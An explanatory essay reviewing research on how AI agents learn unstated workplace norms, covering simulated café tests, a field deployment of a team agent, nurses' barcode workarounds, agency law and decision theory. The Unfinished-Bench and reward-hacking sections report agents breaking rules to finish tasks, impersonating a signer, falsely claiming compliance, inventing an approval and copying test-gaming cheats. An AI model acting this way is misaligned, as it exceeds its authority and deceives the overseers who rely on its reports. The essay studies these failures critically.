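People in an office will react when a newcomer does something wrong, even if they have no list of correct answers. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn a community's rules from such reactions. The model controls a newcomer to a simple simulated café, who has a task such as taking a seat and then leaving. The other customers are also simulated, and one hidden norm applies to everyone.

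The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't know them from its training. They cover where people may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and who gets which seat or door. One bars everyone from leaving by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and a third makes the queue bend one step to the right at the counter. The newcomer can break the norm, but anyone who does gets a red cross that everyone can see.

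The model has 200 steps to watch, act and revise its idea of the norm. It must then apply its final idea in new situations, first in the same café and later in another place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm, and the model succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

| Who controlled the newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a new place |
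|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |

Only Claude Opus 5 succeeded more than half the time, and newer versions may do better. It clearly had trouble with the norms, since it completed 95.7% of the tasks themselves. The human figure covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best attempt at each, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but not how well an average person does.

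The models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that it had to keep its distance from members of other groups. It kept this assumption while other customers made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without getting a red cross, and dropped it only when it got a cross itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms. This raised its success rate on norms it hadn't seen from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did.

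Even a model that found the norm often added rules of its own. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions. In one case it described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and off-limits areas. In the invoice office, an agent might learn to pay the haulage company early but also conclude that it must pay on a Tuesday.

An agent may pick up such extra rules from one person's habits. In *Reading the Room*, a study by an overlapping team, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join a discussion of exam questions. The other participants shared their answers with it only if it followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. They also had personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer used a second model to work out and apply the rule, and the models that followed it best also copied the most quirks.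 They kept copying even when some quirks became burdensome, such as writing a sonnet before answering within a 200-word limit. GPT-5.6 Sol handled irrelevant habits better in NormGym. When Li and colleagues gave all the other customers one, it still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms it had previously mastered. One of many differences between the experiments is that NormGym's visible cross shows exactly which move was wrong, while a refusal to share answers in *Reading the Room* doesn't.

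An agent in the invoice office gets even less help than a refusal would give it, because complaints arrive weeks late and go to the clerks. If agents learn mainly from their own mistakes, they need to make those mistakes where they do no harm and hear about them immediately. An agent practising on last year's invoices can pay the haulage company late a dozen times without delaying any real payment.

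## An AI teammate in more than twenty teams: which unstated norms it broke

A large technology company placed Team Agent, which its developers designed as a "teammate", in more than 20 teams over five months, where real colleagues saw its mistakes. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes how people there reacted.

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, documents and code as it would a new colleague. It followed the group chat and could act without being asked. For example, it could file a bug report if people described a fault in their software, or schedule a meeting if they seemed to need one. It also summarised long threads, searched for documents and gave people private feedback on how they had spoken to colleagues. Its developers gave it a friendly manner and let it react to messages with emojis.

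Each team had its own copy of the agent, with a separate memory. All members signed a consent form before it joined. An administrator then chose which folders, documents and bug reports it could read, and the team could limit its private messages to people who had agreed to receive them. Anyone could hide a message or document from it by adding the tag #NoAgent. Teams could also write instructions for their copy, but the other settings controlled only what it could read and whom it could contact, so they didn't indicate which documents were out of date or when an argument in the chat was friendly.

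### The interviews

Qadri and colleagues relied on what people told them rather than on the chat logs, although the agent sent more than 11,000 responses in over 41,000 conversational turns. Three researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026, for about 45 minutes each. The interviewers had no part in designing the agent and kept the raw interviews from its developers, but they worked for the same organisation, and the developers are co-authors of the paper. Participants may have softened their criticism of an in-house product, although several were blunt.

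The researchers chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews can't show how common either view was. Eleven of the 17 interviewees were software engineers, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. Interviewees could report only the mistakes they had noticed. Another field deployment, *Working Through Representation* (2026), followed experienced users of agents for three months, but they used the agents for work they had chosen themselves, so it is less relevant to what teams expect.

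The interviews are most useful as a collection of incidents. A team might have prevented each incident by writing down a rule, having the agent ask first, or letting it do less at the start, but how well each remedy works depends on the kind of norm.

### Old notes and new versions

Team Agent treated every file in a team's folder as equally current. It quoted old or speculative notes in live discussions as though they were, in one participant's words, "the law of the land". It also compared documents and left comments wherever they conflicted, though often one was a later version of the other. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to a batch of notifications about these supposed errors and lost time going through them. When people brainstormed in the chat, the agent wrote up their ideas as documents that nobody opened.

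The rule "if two versions differ, the later one counts" would have prevented many of the false alarms, and anyone on the team could have stated it. It wouldn't have helped with the speculative notes, because last week's document may be a thought experiment while one from two years ago still applies. Only the people who wrote the documents may know which ones still apply, so the agent should ask them. If it had sent its first three comments to one developer instead of posting all its comments, the developer could have told it that it was looking at different versions of the same thing, and the rest of the team wouldn't have been interrupted.

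### A vice-president and sixteen bugs

On another team, the agent tagged the vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. Qadri and colleagues explain that it confused the vice-president's position in the organisation with a role in the team's daily work. Nobody had thought to tell the agent that vice-presidents don't fix bugs, because a human newcomer would hardly need to be told.

The agent could probably have learned this norm from records. Old bug reports usually show who dealt with which kind of fault, and that person would seldom be a vice-president. Asking any engineer before the first tag would also have worked. Even without either, the agent would have made one mistake instead of sixteen if it had been allowed to tag only one new person until somebody confirmed the choice.

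### The unfinished poster

One participant was working on a poster saved in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link. The poster wasn't ready, and the participant hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet.

Everyone on the team could presumably open the file already, so no access setting would have flagged a problem. A rule against sharing unfinished work would have helped only if the agent had realised that the poster was unfinished. It would have been better for the agent to send the participant a private message such as "Shall I post the link?" The participant certainly knew the answer and could have replied in a few seconds.

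It is much harder to say in general what an agent may pass on. Under the developers' one firm rule, nothing people told the agent in private would reach its copy in the group chat. This protected confidences but also removed useful context. One participant contrasted Team Agent with a good programme manager, who can hear about a problem privately and take it into account without repeating it. Another participant wanted the agent to follow the chat where the team's leaders discussed sensitive plans, and to use discretion elsewhere. A third feared that it would repeat something from a chat of 20 people in one of 1,500.

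One participant said that even the engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information was for everyone and which was only for the team, so nobody could simply have written the boundary down. If the agent asks one engineer, it gets one person's opinion. It is safer to ask whoever the information came from, and not to share it until they answer. Participants didn't trust the agent to do that, and some moved their conversations about hiring to places it couldn't read.

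Their caution seems reasonable in light of a recent test. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed eleven of the strongest language models as employees in simulated companies, with another model playing their colleagues. The tasks were everyday ones, such as updating a TV schedule and telling the right people. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness. The most common failure in discretion and fairness was refusing to reveal something and then hinting at what it was. Professionals who took the same jobs did about as badly on discretion, though they had to learn an unfamiliar company under time pressure.

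The result also shows that writing a rule down does not ensure that an agent follows it. Every check tested something the agent could have learned from the material it had. One task required it to get the sales manager's written agreement before offering an advertiser a new slot, which it could have learned from the advertiser's contract in its files. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model tested, made the offer too early on two of three simulated days. When Barres and colleagues let the models think for longer, failures to do something required fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

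A second model may not catch such mistakes either. Five models judged whether the agent had handled each of these workdays well, using records of the day but not the list of checks. Four of them objected to only 22 to 38% of the days the agent had failed. Some of them noticed the offer to the advertiser and approved of it.

### When a discussion is going well

Team Agent was sometimes good at managing a busy chat. In a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that the two people doing most of the talking continue in a side thread, and a participant thought it had handled this nicely. Another was glad when it proposed a meeting to end a long exchange. But when colleagues on a third team were having a lively discussion, it mistook their different points of view for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting, although they were happy to carry on in the chat.

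No rule based on the number of messages could distinguish the second case from the third. In the third case the agent did ask first, but the question itself caused trouble. One participant pointed out that when someone proposes a meeting in front of everyone, two colleagues who don't want to meet have to turn each other down publicly. The agent would have done better to ask one of them privately, or to start by offering summaries only on request. With the summaries, a team could see how well the agent followed their discussions before letting it step in.

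The AI teammate also took a sarcastic remark seriously and privately told the person who made it that the tone was inappropriate. One participant said they now felt they had to be "super positive all the time", and another suspected that their team had begun to use the chat less. The team could easily have started smaller by leaving out feedback on people's tone.

Emoji reactions caused a subtler problem. On many teams, a reaction to a message means that someone has seen it and may be dealing with it. One participant noticed that colleagues had stopped answering requests for help after the agent reacted to them, because they assumed someone was already helping. The rule that people should only react to a request for help if they are going to help is easy to state once they have noticed it. But before the agent arrived, the team had no reason to think their reactions followed a rule.

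### What people found useful

The same initiative also produced some of the agent's best work. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. It messaged another participant whose work had drifted from the team's plan, and they were glad of the correction. The agent was also useful on request. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had overlooked, and the lead approved it. Participants also used it for routine administration and for keeping up with other teams' projects.

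Most of these successes came from reading widely, while most of the trouble came from what the agent then did in front of everyone. A team could therefore let it search freely but have it report its findings to one person first. In the invoice office, it could compare every supplier's prices overnight and send the senior clerk a list of the odd ones, but it shouldn't write to the suppliers.

### Nine people and one intern

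It isn't always clear who the agent reports to. One participant compared it to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". Teammates may also want different things from it. One participant wanted an agent that would challenge people when they talked nonsense, while others disliked being told what to do by a machine. One team gave its agent a name and called it "she". Elsewhere, a participant was put off by the agent's friendliness, and another never wanted praise from it. The agent can adapt to each person in private messages, but everyone in the group chat has to accept the same behaviour.

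Ranking people by seniority is the simplest way to settle such conflicts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated user an authority level from 1 to 10, and the model had to follow the user with the higher level when instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always picked the right instructions, but its accuracy in carrying them out fell from 94.2% when users agreed to 86.8% when they didn't. In a separate test on confidential information, it scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping the information from the wrong people but only 60.4 for giving the right people what they asked for, so its caution had a drawback, as did the developers' wall around private conversations.

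Yang and colleagues stress that they used a fixed ranking only for the test. They think authority in real workplaces should depend on who owns something, who has delegated a decision and who has consented. For example, a vice-president outranks the person who made the poster, but isn't necessarily the right person to decide whether it's ready.

Rank is also a poor guide to who can release the agent from a promise. Suppose the agent has promised the senior clerk that it will hold an invoice until she has phoned the supplier, and another clerk tells it not to wait. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that only the person who received the promise can cancel it, unless she or the organisation's policy has authorised someone else. They tested six models in scripted office chats. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a promise made to somebody else in 83% of runs when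 a colleague directly cancelled it, and in every run when the requester's manager did.

Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions explaining who may cancel a request and telling the agent to check with the requester if anyone else tried. After that, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise without checking when the wrong person cancelled it. The paragraph helped much less with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that had a different problem. It would acknowledge a valid cancellation, then carry out the promise anyway a few messages later. This happened in 67% of runs without the paragraph and 62% with it. When the model kept a running list of its promises, the figure fell to 6%, but without the paragraph it also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them, so an agent like this needs both the list and the paragraph.

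These chats were short and artificial, but they suggest that a team could usefully write down who decides about a document, a bug or a promise, so that the agent can at least ask the right person. Nine people can probably agree on that, even if they never agree on how blunt the agent should be or when a debate has gone on too long.

### Earning more freedom

Several participants thought the agent had too much freedom too soon. One said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another explained that a junior colleague gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. Some teams had already worked this way, for example by keeping the agent in their internal chat, where they could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Qadri and colleagues likewise advise designers that the agent should start with narrow limits, which the team should relax as it proves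 itself.

Participants also noticed a weakness in the comparison with a junior colleague. A person who is excellent at debugging usually also knows not to interrupt a meeting, but Team Agent could find obscure bugs and still get the social norms wrong. Success at one kind of task is therefore a poor reason to trust it with another. If an agent matches 400 invoices correctly, the office can let it match the next 400 alone, but still doesn't know whether the agent can write a tactful payment query. The team also needs to check the agent's work before relaxing a limit, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the work is good. One participant, for example, had stopped trusting the agent early on and ignored it.

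Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that trust, identity and a sense of responsibility sustain people's behaviour in organisations, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. A junior colleague who has embarrassed herself in front of a vice-president will remember it, but whatever an agent learns from a mistake has to be stored in one of these. When a participant told Team Agent to respond less often, it replied with a cheerful "Sure", but the participant did not know where, or whether, it had recorded the instruction. A page of current limits and corrections that everyone on the team can read and edit would solve this.

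Qadri and colleagues also want software to give agents their own kind of permissions. Team Agent had the same access as a human colleague, which had always relied on people's sense of what to leave alone. People also found it hard to trace and reverse the agent's changes in shared documents. If the software had marked everything the agent did and let people undo it all at once, the developers could have removed the mistaken comments in a minute, though people would still have remembered the poster.

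Their other main proposal is a code of conduct for agents, which one participant had suggested. Some rules would apply to the whole company, and each team would negotiate others, including which conversations are for people only and who is responsible for what the agent does. They want teams to decide whether to have an agent at all, because people who felt it was forced on them were less patient with its mistakes. Formal consent wasn't always enough. One participant didn't remember anyone agreeing to private messages from the agent, although the system required agreement, and the researchers note that much depends on how an administrator explains and sets up the list.

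Qadri and colleagues have not tested these proposals. A code would cover the emojis and the vice-president well but the lively discussion badly. The team would also have to add to it after each incident, because a team writing one before the agent arrived would probably not have thought of the emojis or the vice-president.

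## Hospital nurses and barcode scanners: when practice departs from the official rule

The teams that worked with Team Agent had seldom written down the norms it broke. Hospitals, by contrast, have an exact written rule for giving medicines, but nurses often depart from it. If a hospital asked an agent to help with the medicine round "the way the ward does it", the agent would have to work out whether the hospital meant the written rule or the nurses' usual practice.

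Under the rule, a nurse scans her badge, fetches the medicines, compares the labels with the patient's electronic record, scans each medicine's barcode, scans the patient's wristband, gives the medicines and records that she gave them. If something doesn't match, the computer shows or sounds an alert. She can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses at five American hospitals used these scanners between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed 29 of them, sat in on staff meetings and read a month of override records from four of the hospitals. At one hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers listed 202 ways the handling of medicines could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

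The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, the nurse or doctor leaves out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In one, the nurse records a dose before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven change a step or add one that nobody authorised. Some staff made copies of patients' wristband barcodes and scanned those instead of the wristbands. They stuck the copies on doorjambs, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves. Others carried several patients' medicines at once, scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet, or muted the alarm.

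Koppel and colleagues traced these habits to 31 probable causes. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and batteries died. Some carts didn't fit through the door, so the nurse scanned the patient in the room while the alert appeared on a screen in the corridor. On some medicines, a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Most workarounds had many possible causes (giving a medicine without scanning it had 19), which is one reason the researchers doubt that repeating the rules will help much.

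In December 2005, nurses overrode the barcode system for 31,772 of 307,698 doses (10.3%). For 24,620 of those 31,772 doses, more than three-quarters, the only explanation was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Nurses also overrode the check on the patient's identity on 6,035 of 142,203 occasions (4.2%), mostly because the wristband was missing or unreadable.

These override rates don't measure how common workarounds are. The system allows overrides and records them, but when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband on the doorjamb, the log shows what looks like a correct scan. An agent that learned the medicine round from these logs might well conclude that the ward with the most copied wristbands was the most careful.

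Some departures from the rule are sensible. A nurse may decide not to wake a sleeping patient just to scan his wristband before starting a drip, or may give an urgent medicine before scanning anything. Others are dangerous. The copied wristbands are probably the clearest case, because a nurse can scan the right patient's barcode while standing beside the wrong patient. Still others are hard to classify. Suppose a doctor orders 4 mg of morphine, the pharmacy sends a 10 mg syringe, and the nurse gives 4 mg but lets the computer record 10 mg because correcting the entry takes extra steps. The patient got the right dose, but the next nurse will read that he got 10 mg.

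Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not measure how often patients were harmed. They do have evidence that the scanners are worth using, because in a later year at the four hospitals, nurses apparently responded to 23,828 alerts by changing the medicine or the patient instead of overriding the alert. Barcode workarounds were still a problem in 2024, when the patient safety organisation ECRI put them among its ten main concerns for the year, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024).

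### Follow the manual or copy the staff

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, distinguishes work as imagined from work as done. The people who designed the scanning procedure imagined an awake patient with a dry wristband, in a room the cart could enter. Nurses adjust the procedure when the patient or room is different. Hollnagel argues that such adjustments are usually why work goes well, and occasionally why it goes wrong. If he is right, an agent can't tell good practice from bad by checking whether it departs from the procedure.

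In a work-to-rule, a protest long used by trade unions, employees do exactly what the regulations require, without their usual adjustments, and the work slows down or stops. The political scientist James C. Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who stopped the city's traffic by obeying the whole traffic code. An agent that follows the manual to the letter does the same thing, though not in protest. In the invoice office, it would hold the invoice for every delivery of screws because of a small difference in the count.

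Copying the staff has its own danger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. She studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers examined it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve. By Vaughan's account, they were mostly following NASA's procedures, but their idea of normal damage had changed.

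A nurse who has scanned copied wristbands for a year without a mistake has the same kind of evidence. Koppel and colleagues suspect that hospitals had already adopted some workarounds as "best practices", in which case the researchers would not have counted them. An agent that learned from the staff after that would have no sign that the practice had ever been a shortcut. The idea is easier to apply after an accident than before one, because a safe practice would also produce a long run without trouble, and most customs that drift from the manual never cause an accident.

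### What the law makes of a custom

People have always delegated work with incomplete instructions, and courts have had to decide what those instructions allowed. The courts' rules are for people and companies, not software, but they answer the same question, and judges have tested them in real disputes.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency summarizes American law on people who act for others. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) prints with examples, covers actual authority, meaning what the principal has allowed. A human agent may do what the principal's words or conduct indicate, and anything "necessary or incidental" to her objectives, as he reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. If he knows what she means by a phrase, that meaning counts. If he doesn't, the test is how a reasonable person in his position would understand it, given the circumstances he has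 noticed and his duty to her. For example, a courier hired to drive a parcel across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. In a real case, a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed a hospital admission form for a client that included an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration. The court held that he had no authority to agree to that.

By this test, "as we usually do" probably covers paying the haulage company early, because the head of finance wants suppliers she can rely on and the early payment costs little. It doesn't cover splitting an invoice for a spare part. A reasonable person would see that the signature limit exists so that a manager looks at large payments, and that splitting the invoice prevents this. But section 2.02 tests the agent's understanding and gives little help with how a staff habit becomes something the principal has allowed.

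The missing condition appears in an Arkansas Supreme Court decision, *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc* (1937). John Holman sold insurance in Texarkana. In November 1935 a wholesale company wanted cover against theft by a new collector, and Holman said the cover would start that day, before the insurer had approved it. The collector worked for a week and disappeared with several hundred dollars and the company's car. The insurer refused to pay. Holman replied that he had been giving such immediate cover for ten years and nobody had ever told him he couldn't.

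The court sided with the insurer. It accepted that a principal who goes along with a series of acts authorises similar ones in future, but held that she must know about the acts to go along with them. Holman could name only three earlier bonds of this type that he had arranged for this insurer, and could not show that its general agent had known he was promising immediate cover. The court contrasted this with a case about a fire that destroyed 200 bales of cotton. A local agent in that case had also promised cover from the day of the application, but the insurer was bound because he had done so for years with its knowledge. The ten-year habit in Holman's case would also have been enough if the insurer had known about it.

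Commercial law has a more detailed scheme for contracts between businesses. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), the state's text of a section of the Uniform Commercial Code, defines three sorts of custom:

- A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a trade or place that people can expect it. If everyone who sells screws by weight treats the number on the order as approximate, the contract can mean that too.
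- A course of dealing is how the same two parties behaved in earlier transactions.
- A course of performance is how they behave under the present contract when it calls for the same thing repeatedly. It exists only if the other side knows what is being done, has a chance to object, and accepts it.

Where the written terms and these three can't reasonably be read together, the written terms prevail. However, a course of performance can be evidence that a party has waived or changed a written term. So a custom can displace a written term only if the other side has seen the custom and could have stopped it. If the code's test applied inside the invoice office, thirty split invoices would not have changed the signature limit, because the head of finance never knew of them.

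### The robot and the vase

Economists have long held that nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, because the drafters can't foresee everything, some events are too hard to describe or prove, and it is sometimes wiser to leave a term open until more is known. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the same is true of the reward functions that specify which outcomes an AI system should seek, and that gaps in them are therefore normal.

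In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't affect the reward. A human worker paid the same way would walk round it, because her contract also has implied terms. She knows that people would blame her for the breakage, make her pay or stop hiring her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict what a community would punish, as she does. They don't think anyone could simply install the norms, because the right answer varies too much with the situation. For example, people wouldn't care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients.

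This explains well why an agent should pay attention to more than its instructions. It is less useful for the split invoices, because the agent would have to know whose disapproval counts. The foreman and the clerks would blame a colleague who left a machine idle because a signature was missing, while an auditor would blame the one who split the bill. People would also disagree about a nurse who holds up a busy round to look for a working scanner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that people turn to courts and lawyers in hard cases. They also cite economic work on who should have the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. The foreman has no right to decide about the signature limit, so his disapproval doesn't settle whether the invoice should be split.

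The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for what can be measured draw effort away from what can't. A hospital that rewarded nurses for a high scanning rate would probably find more of them scanning barcodes stuck to doorjambs. Anyone who trains an agent by rewarding finished tasks should expect something similar.

### A rule in a document and a user who has left

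*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow a rule that prevents them from finishing a task. The researchers invented seven organisations, including a payments company, a health system and a university, and wrote staff directories, internal documents and old chat messages for them. In each of 97 scenarios, a user hands over an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can complete it only by breaking a rule, for example by making a payment without a second signature. The people who could approve the action are away, so the agent should do what it can within the rules, then stop and report.

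Each scenario came in three versions. In the first, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In the second, the user stated the same rule in the instructions. The third had no rule and allowed the action, to check that agents weren't just timid. Lee and colleagues also varied how hard the software pushed. In half of the runs that had a rule, it told the agent at the start to see the task through to completion, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. They call this persistence. The average violation rates for the 12 models were:

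| Where the rule stood | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rule before breaking it. In 98.3% of the document violations with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. Another model reviewed a sample of these runs and found that the agent had written the rule down before acting in 89% of them. The most common reason for breaking the rule anyway was to pursue the user's goal.

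One agent, running on Gemma 4 12B, was assigned to pay out a research grant that had only one of its two required signatures. The procedure included an exception for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. The agent tried to sign as another person, failed, and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the software sent it back to work a second time, it noted what the exception was for and then used it. It reported paying "as per the documentation". When the user stated the rule, the same model withheld the payment through all six reminders.

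Repeated reminders were only part of the cause, since half of the violations that occurred only with persistence came before the first reminder, when the agent had simply been told to finish. The agent's own reports were a poor safeguard. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of the 19 violations checked, and in one run it invented an emailed approval from a chief financial officer.

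The models varied widely around these averages. With persistence and the rule in a document, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%. GLM 5.3 still took the action in 94.3% of runs where no rule forbade it, so a model can be obedient without being too cautious to be useful. Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models and none of the leading closed ones.

The benchmark covers only half of the problem in the ward or the invoice office. In its scenarios, stopping is always right, and every written rule is still in force; none has been abandoned for years by everyone, including the manager who wrote it. An agent trained only on these scenarios might follow abandoned rules too. Still, given the difference between the two rows of the table, anyone who relies on a limit in a procedure manual should repeat it in the agent's instructions.

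### A cheat marked "accepted"

The agents in Unfinished-Bench had no colleagues to imitate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code that special-cased the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

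Some agents could also open a record of what their teammates had submitted. Software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents. The results below are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
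| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark, and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid attributes this to the agents reading the mark as permission. That fits the difference between the accepted and the reversed cheats, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied cheats that the record showed as rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a working example of how to pass the faulty test, which every honest program failed.

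No person had accepted anything; a program had compared some outputs and attached a word. This is a problem for an agent that learns from an office's records, because the word "paid" beside each half of a split invoice is the same sort of label. An agent that sees it often enough may start splitting invoices even if its instructions forbid the practice. Telling the agent that the record is for information only may not help much. When Vaid added such a note for another model, gpt-4.1, the cheating rate fell only from 86% to 80%.

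The results again depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid tested only programming problems with one broken test each, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments therefore don't show how often agents would copy a dubious custom in an office where the rule is vaguer and the custom is sometimes right.

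### Agreed exception or lapse

When an agent finds staff doing something the manual forbids, it can start by finding out who knows about it. If only the people who do it know, they can't have permission, however long they have done it. This is why Holman's ten years did not establish permission. A principal who knows of a practice but keeps objecting to it has not agreed to it either. According to Koppel and colleagues, hospital committees routinely discussed barcode workarounds, and hospitals ran campaigns to teach nurses not to use them. The agent should therefore look for signs that the person in charge of the rule saw the practice, could have stopped it and let it continue. The 25 payments without a signature would meet this standard if the manager had agreed to them beforehand.

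It also matters whom the practice protects and who bears the risk if it goes wrong. A nurse who lets a patient sleep does it for the patient, while a nurse who uses a copied barcode saves herself a walk and the patient loses a check. That comparison is a little unfair, since she may spend the time she saves with someone who needs her. The split invoice is even harder to judge, because it helps the firm when a machine is standing idle. A good purpose is a reason to ask for an exception, but the rule still applies until someone grants one.

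The most useful check is to imagine someone stating the practice openly. Nurses in the study gave reasons like "patient asleep" for overrides, but a nurse is unlikely to type "scanned the copy on the doorjamb". The clerks could tell the head of finance that they pay the haulage company early, and she would probably thank them, but they would be reluctant to tell her about the two invoices of €2,900. Such reluctance is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a lapse, because some good practices also stay hidden, as they did in Bernstein's phone factory.

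A practice should also be acceptable to the people who carry the risk and to whoever set the rule, not only to the colleagues who have grown used to it. Engineers and managers had discussed the damage to the shuttle's seals in formal reviews and still found the practice acceptable, but astronauts said after the accident that nobody had told them.

If the agent asks the head of finance about the practice, it has to describe it fully. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets this standard for human agents who want to do something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a benefit from a supplier. The principal's consent protects them only if they have disclosed every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The same standard suits the split invoices. If the agent asks "May I speed up payments for urgent spare parts?", the head of finance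 may well say yes, but she will not have agreed to bypass her managers' signatures.

A manager may approve of a practice only for the people who follow it now. A ward sister who lets an experienced nurse skip a scan is relying on that nurse to recognise the patient's face. An agent that schedules the round can't do that, so it shouldn't assume that the permission extends to it. A head of finance might let the clerks pay for an urgent part first and get the signature the next morning, but require the agent to phone a manager before it pays. Once she has written that down, nobody in the office needs to split an invoice to pay for an urgent part.

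## One doubtful invoice: working out whether to ask

The head of finance could settle most of the agent's doubts about payments, but every question takes up her time, and she won't always know the answer. Decision theory can help work out which questions are worth asking. The value of information is how much learning something before making a decision improves the expected result. Ronald Howard, an American engineer, illustrated this in 1966 with a company bidding for a contract and a clairvoyant who knows its competitors' lowest bid. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than the amount by which knowing that bid would raise its expected profit.

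### Pay, hold or ask

The firm that services the fire extinguishers sends an invoice for €640, and the agent can't find a purchase order for it. Based on the accounts, the agent is 90% sure the office pays such invoices. Suppose paying an invoice the office would have held costs €200 on average, because the clerks spend hours getting the money back and don't always succeed. Holding an invoice the office would have paid costs €30 in late fees and apologies, and asking the head of finance costs €5 in time.

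| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay | 10% × €200 = €20 |
| Hold | 90% × €30 = €27 |
| Ask, if the answer is always right | €5 |

If the agent couldn't ask, it should pay the invoice. Paying has an expected loss of €20, which a reliable answer would avoid, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than €20.

For any other level of confidence p, paying costs 200(1 − p) and holding costs 30p. Asking is cheaper than paying when p is below 97.5%, and cheaper than holding when p is above about 17%. The range is wide because a wrong payment is expensive. If the clerks could get the money back with one email, a wrong payment would cost only €20, and the agent should then pay without asking whenever it was more than 75% sure.

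The calculation applies only where the agent is allowed to choose between asking and paying without asking. If a €6,000 payment requires a manager's signature, the calculation can't justify paying without it, however sure the agent is that the manager would sign.

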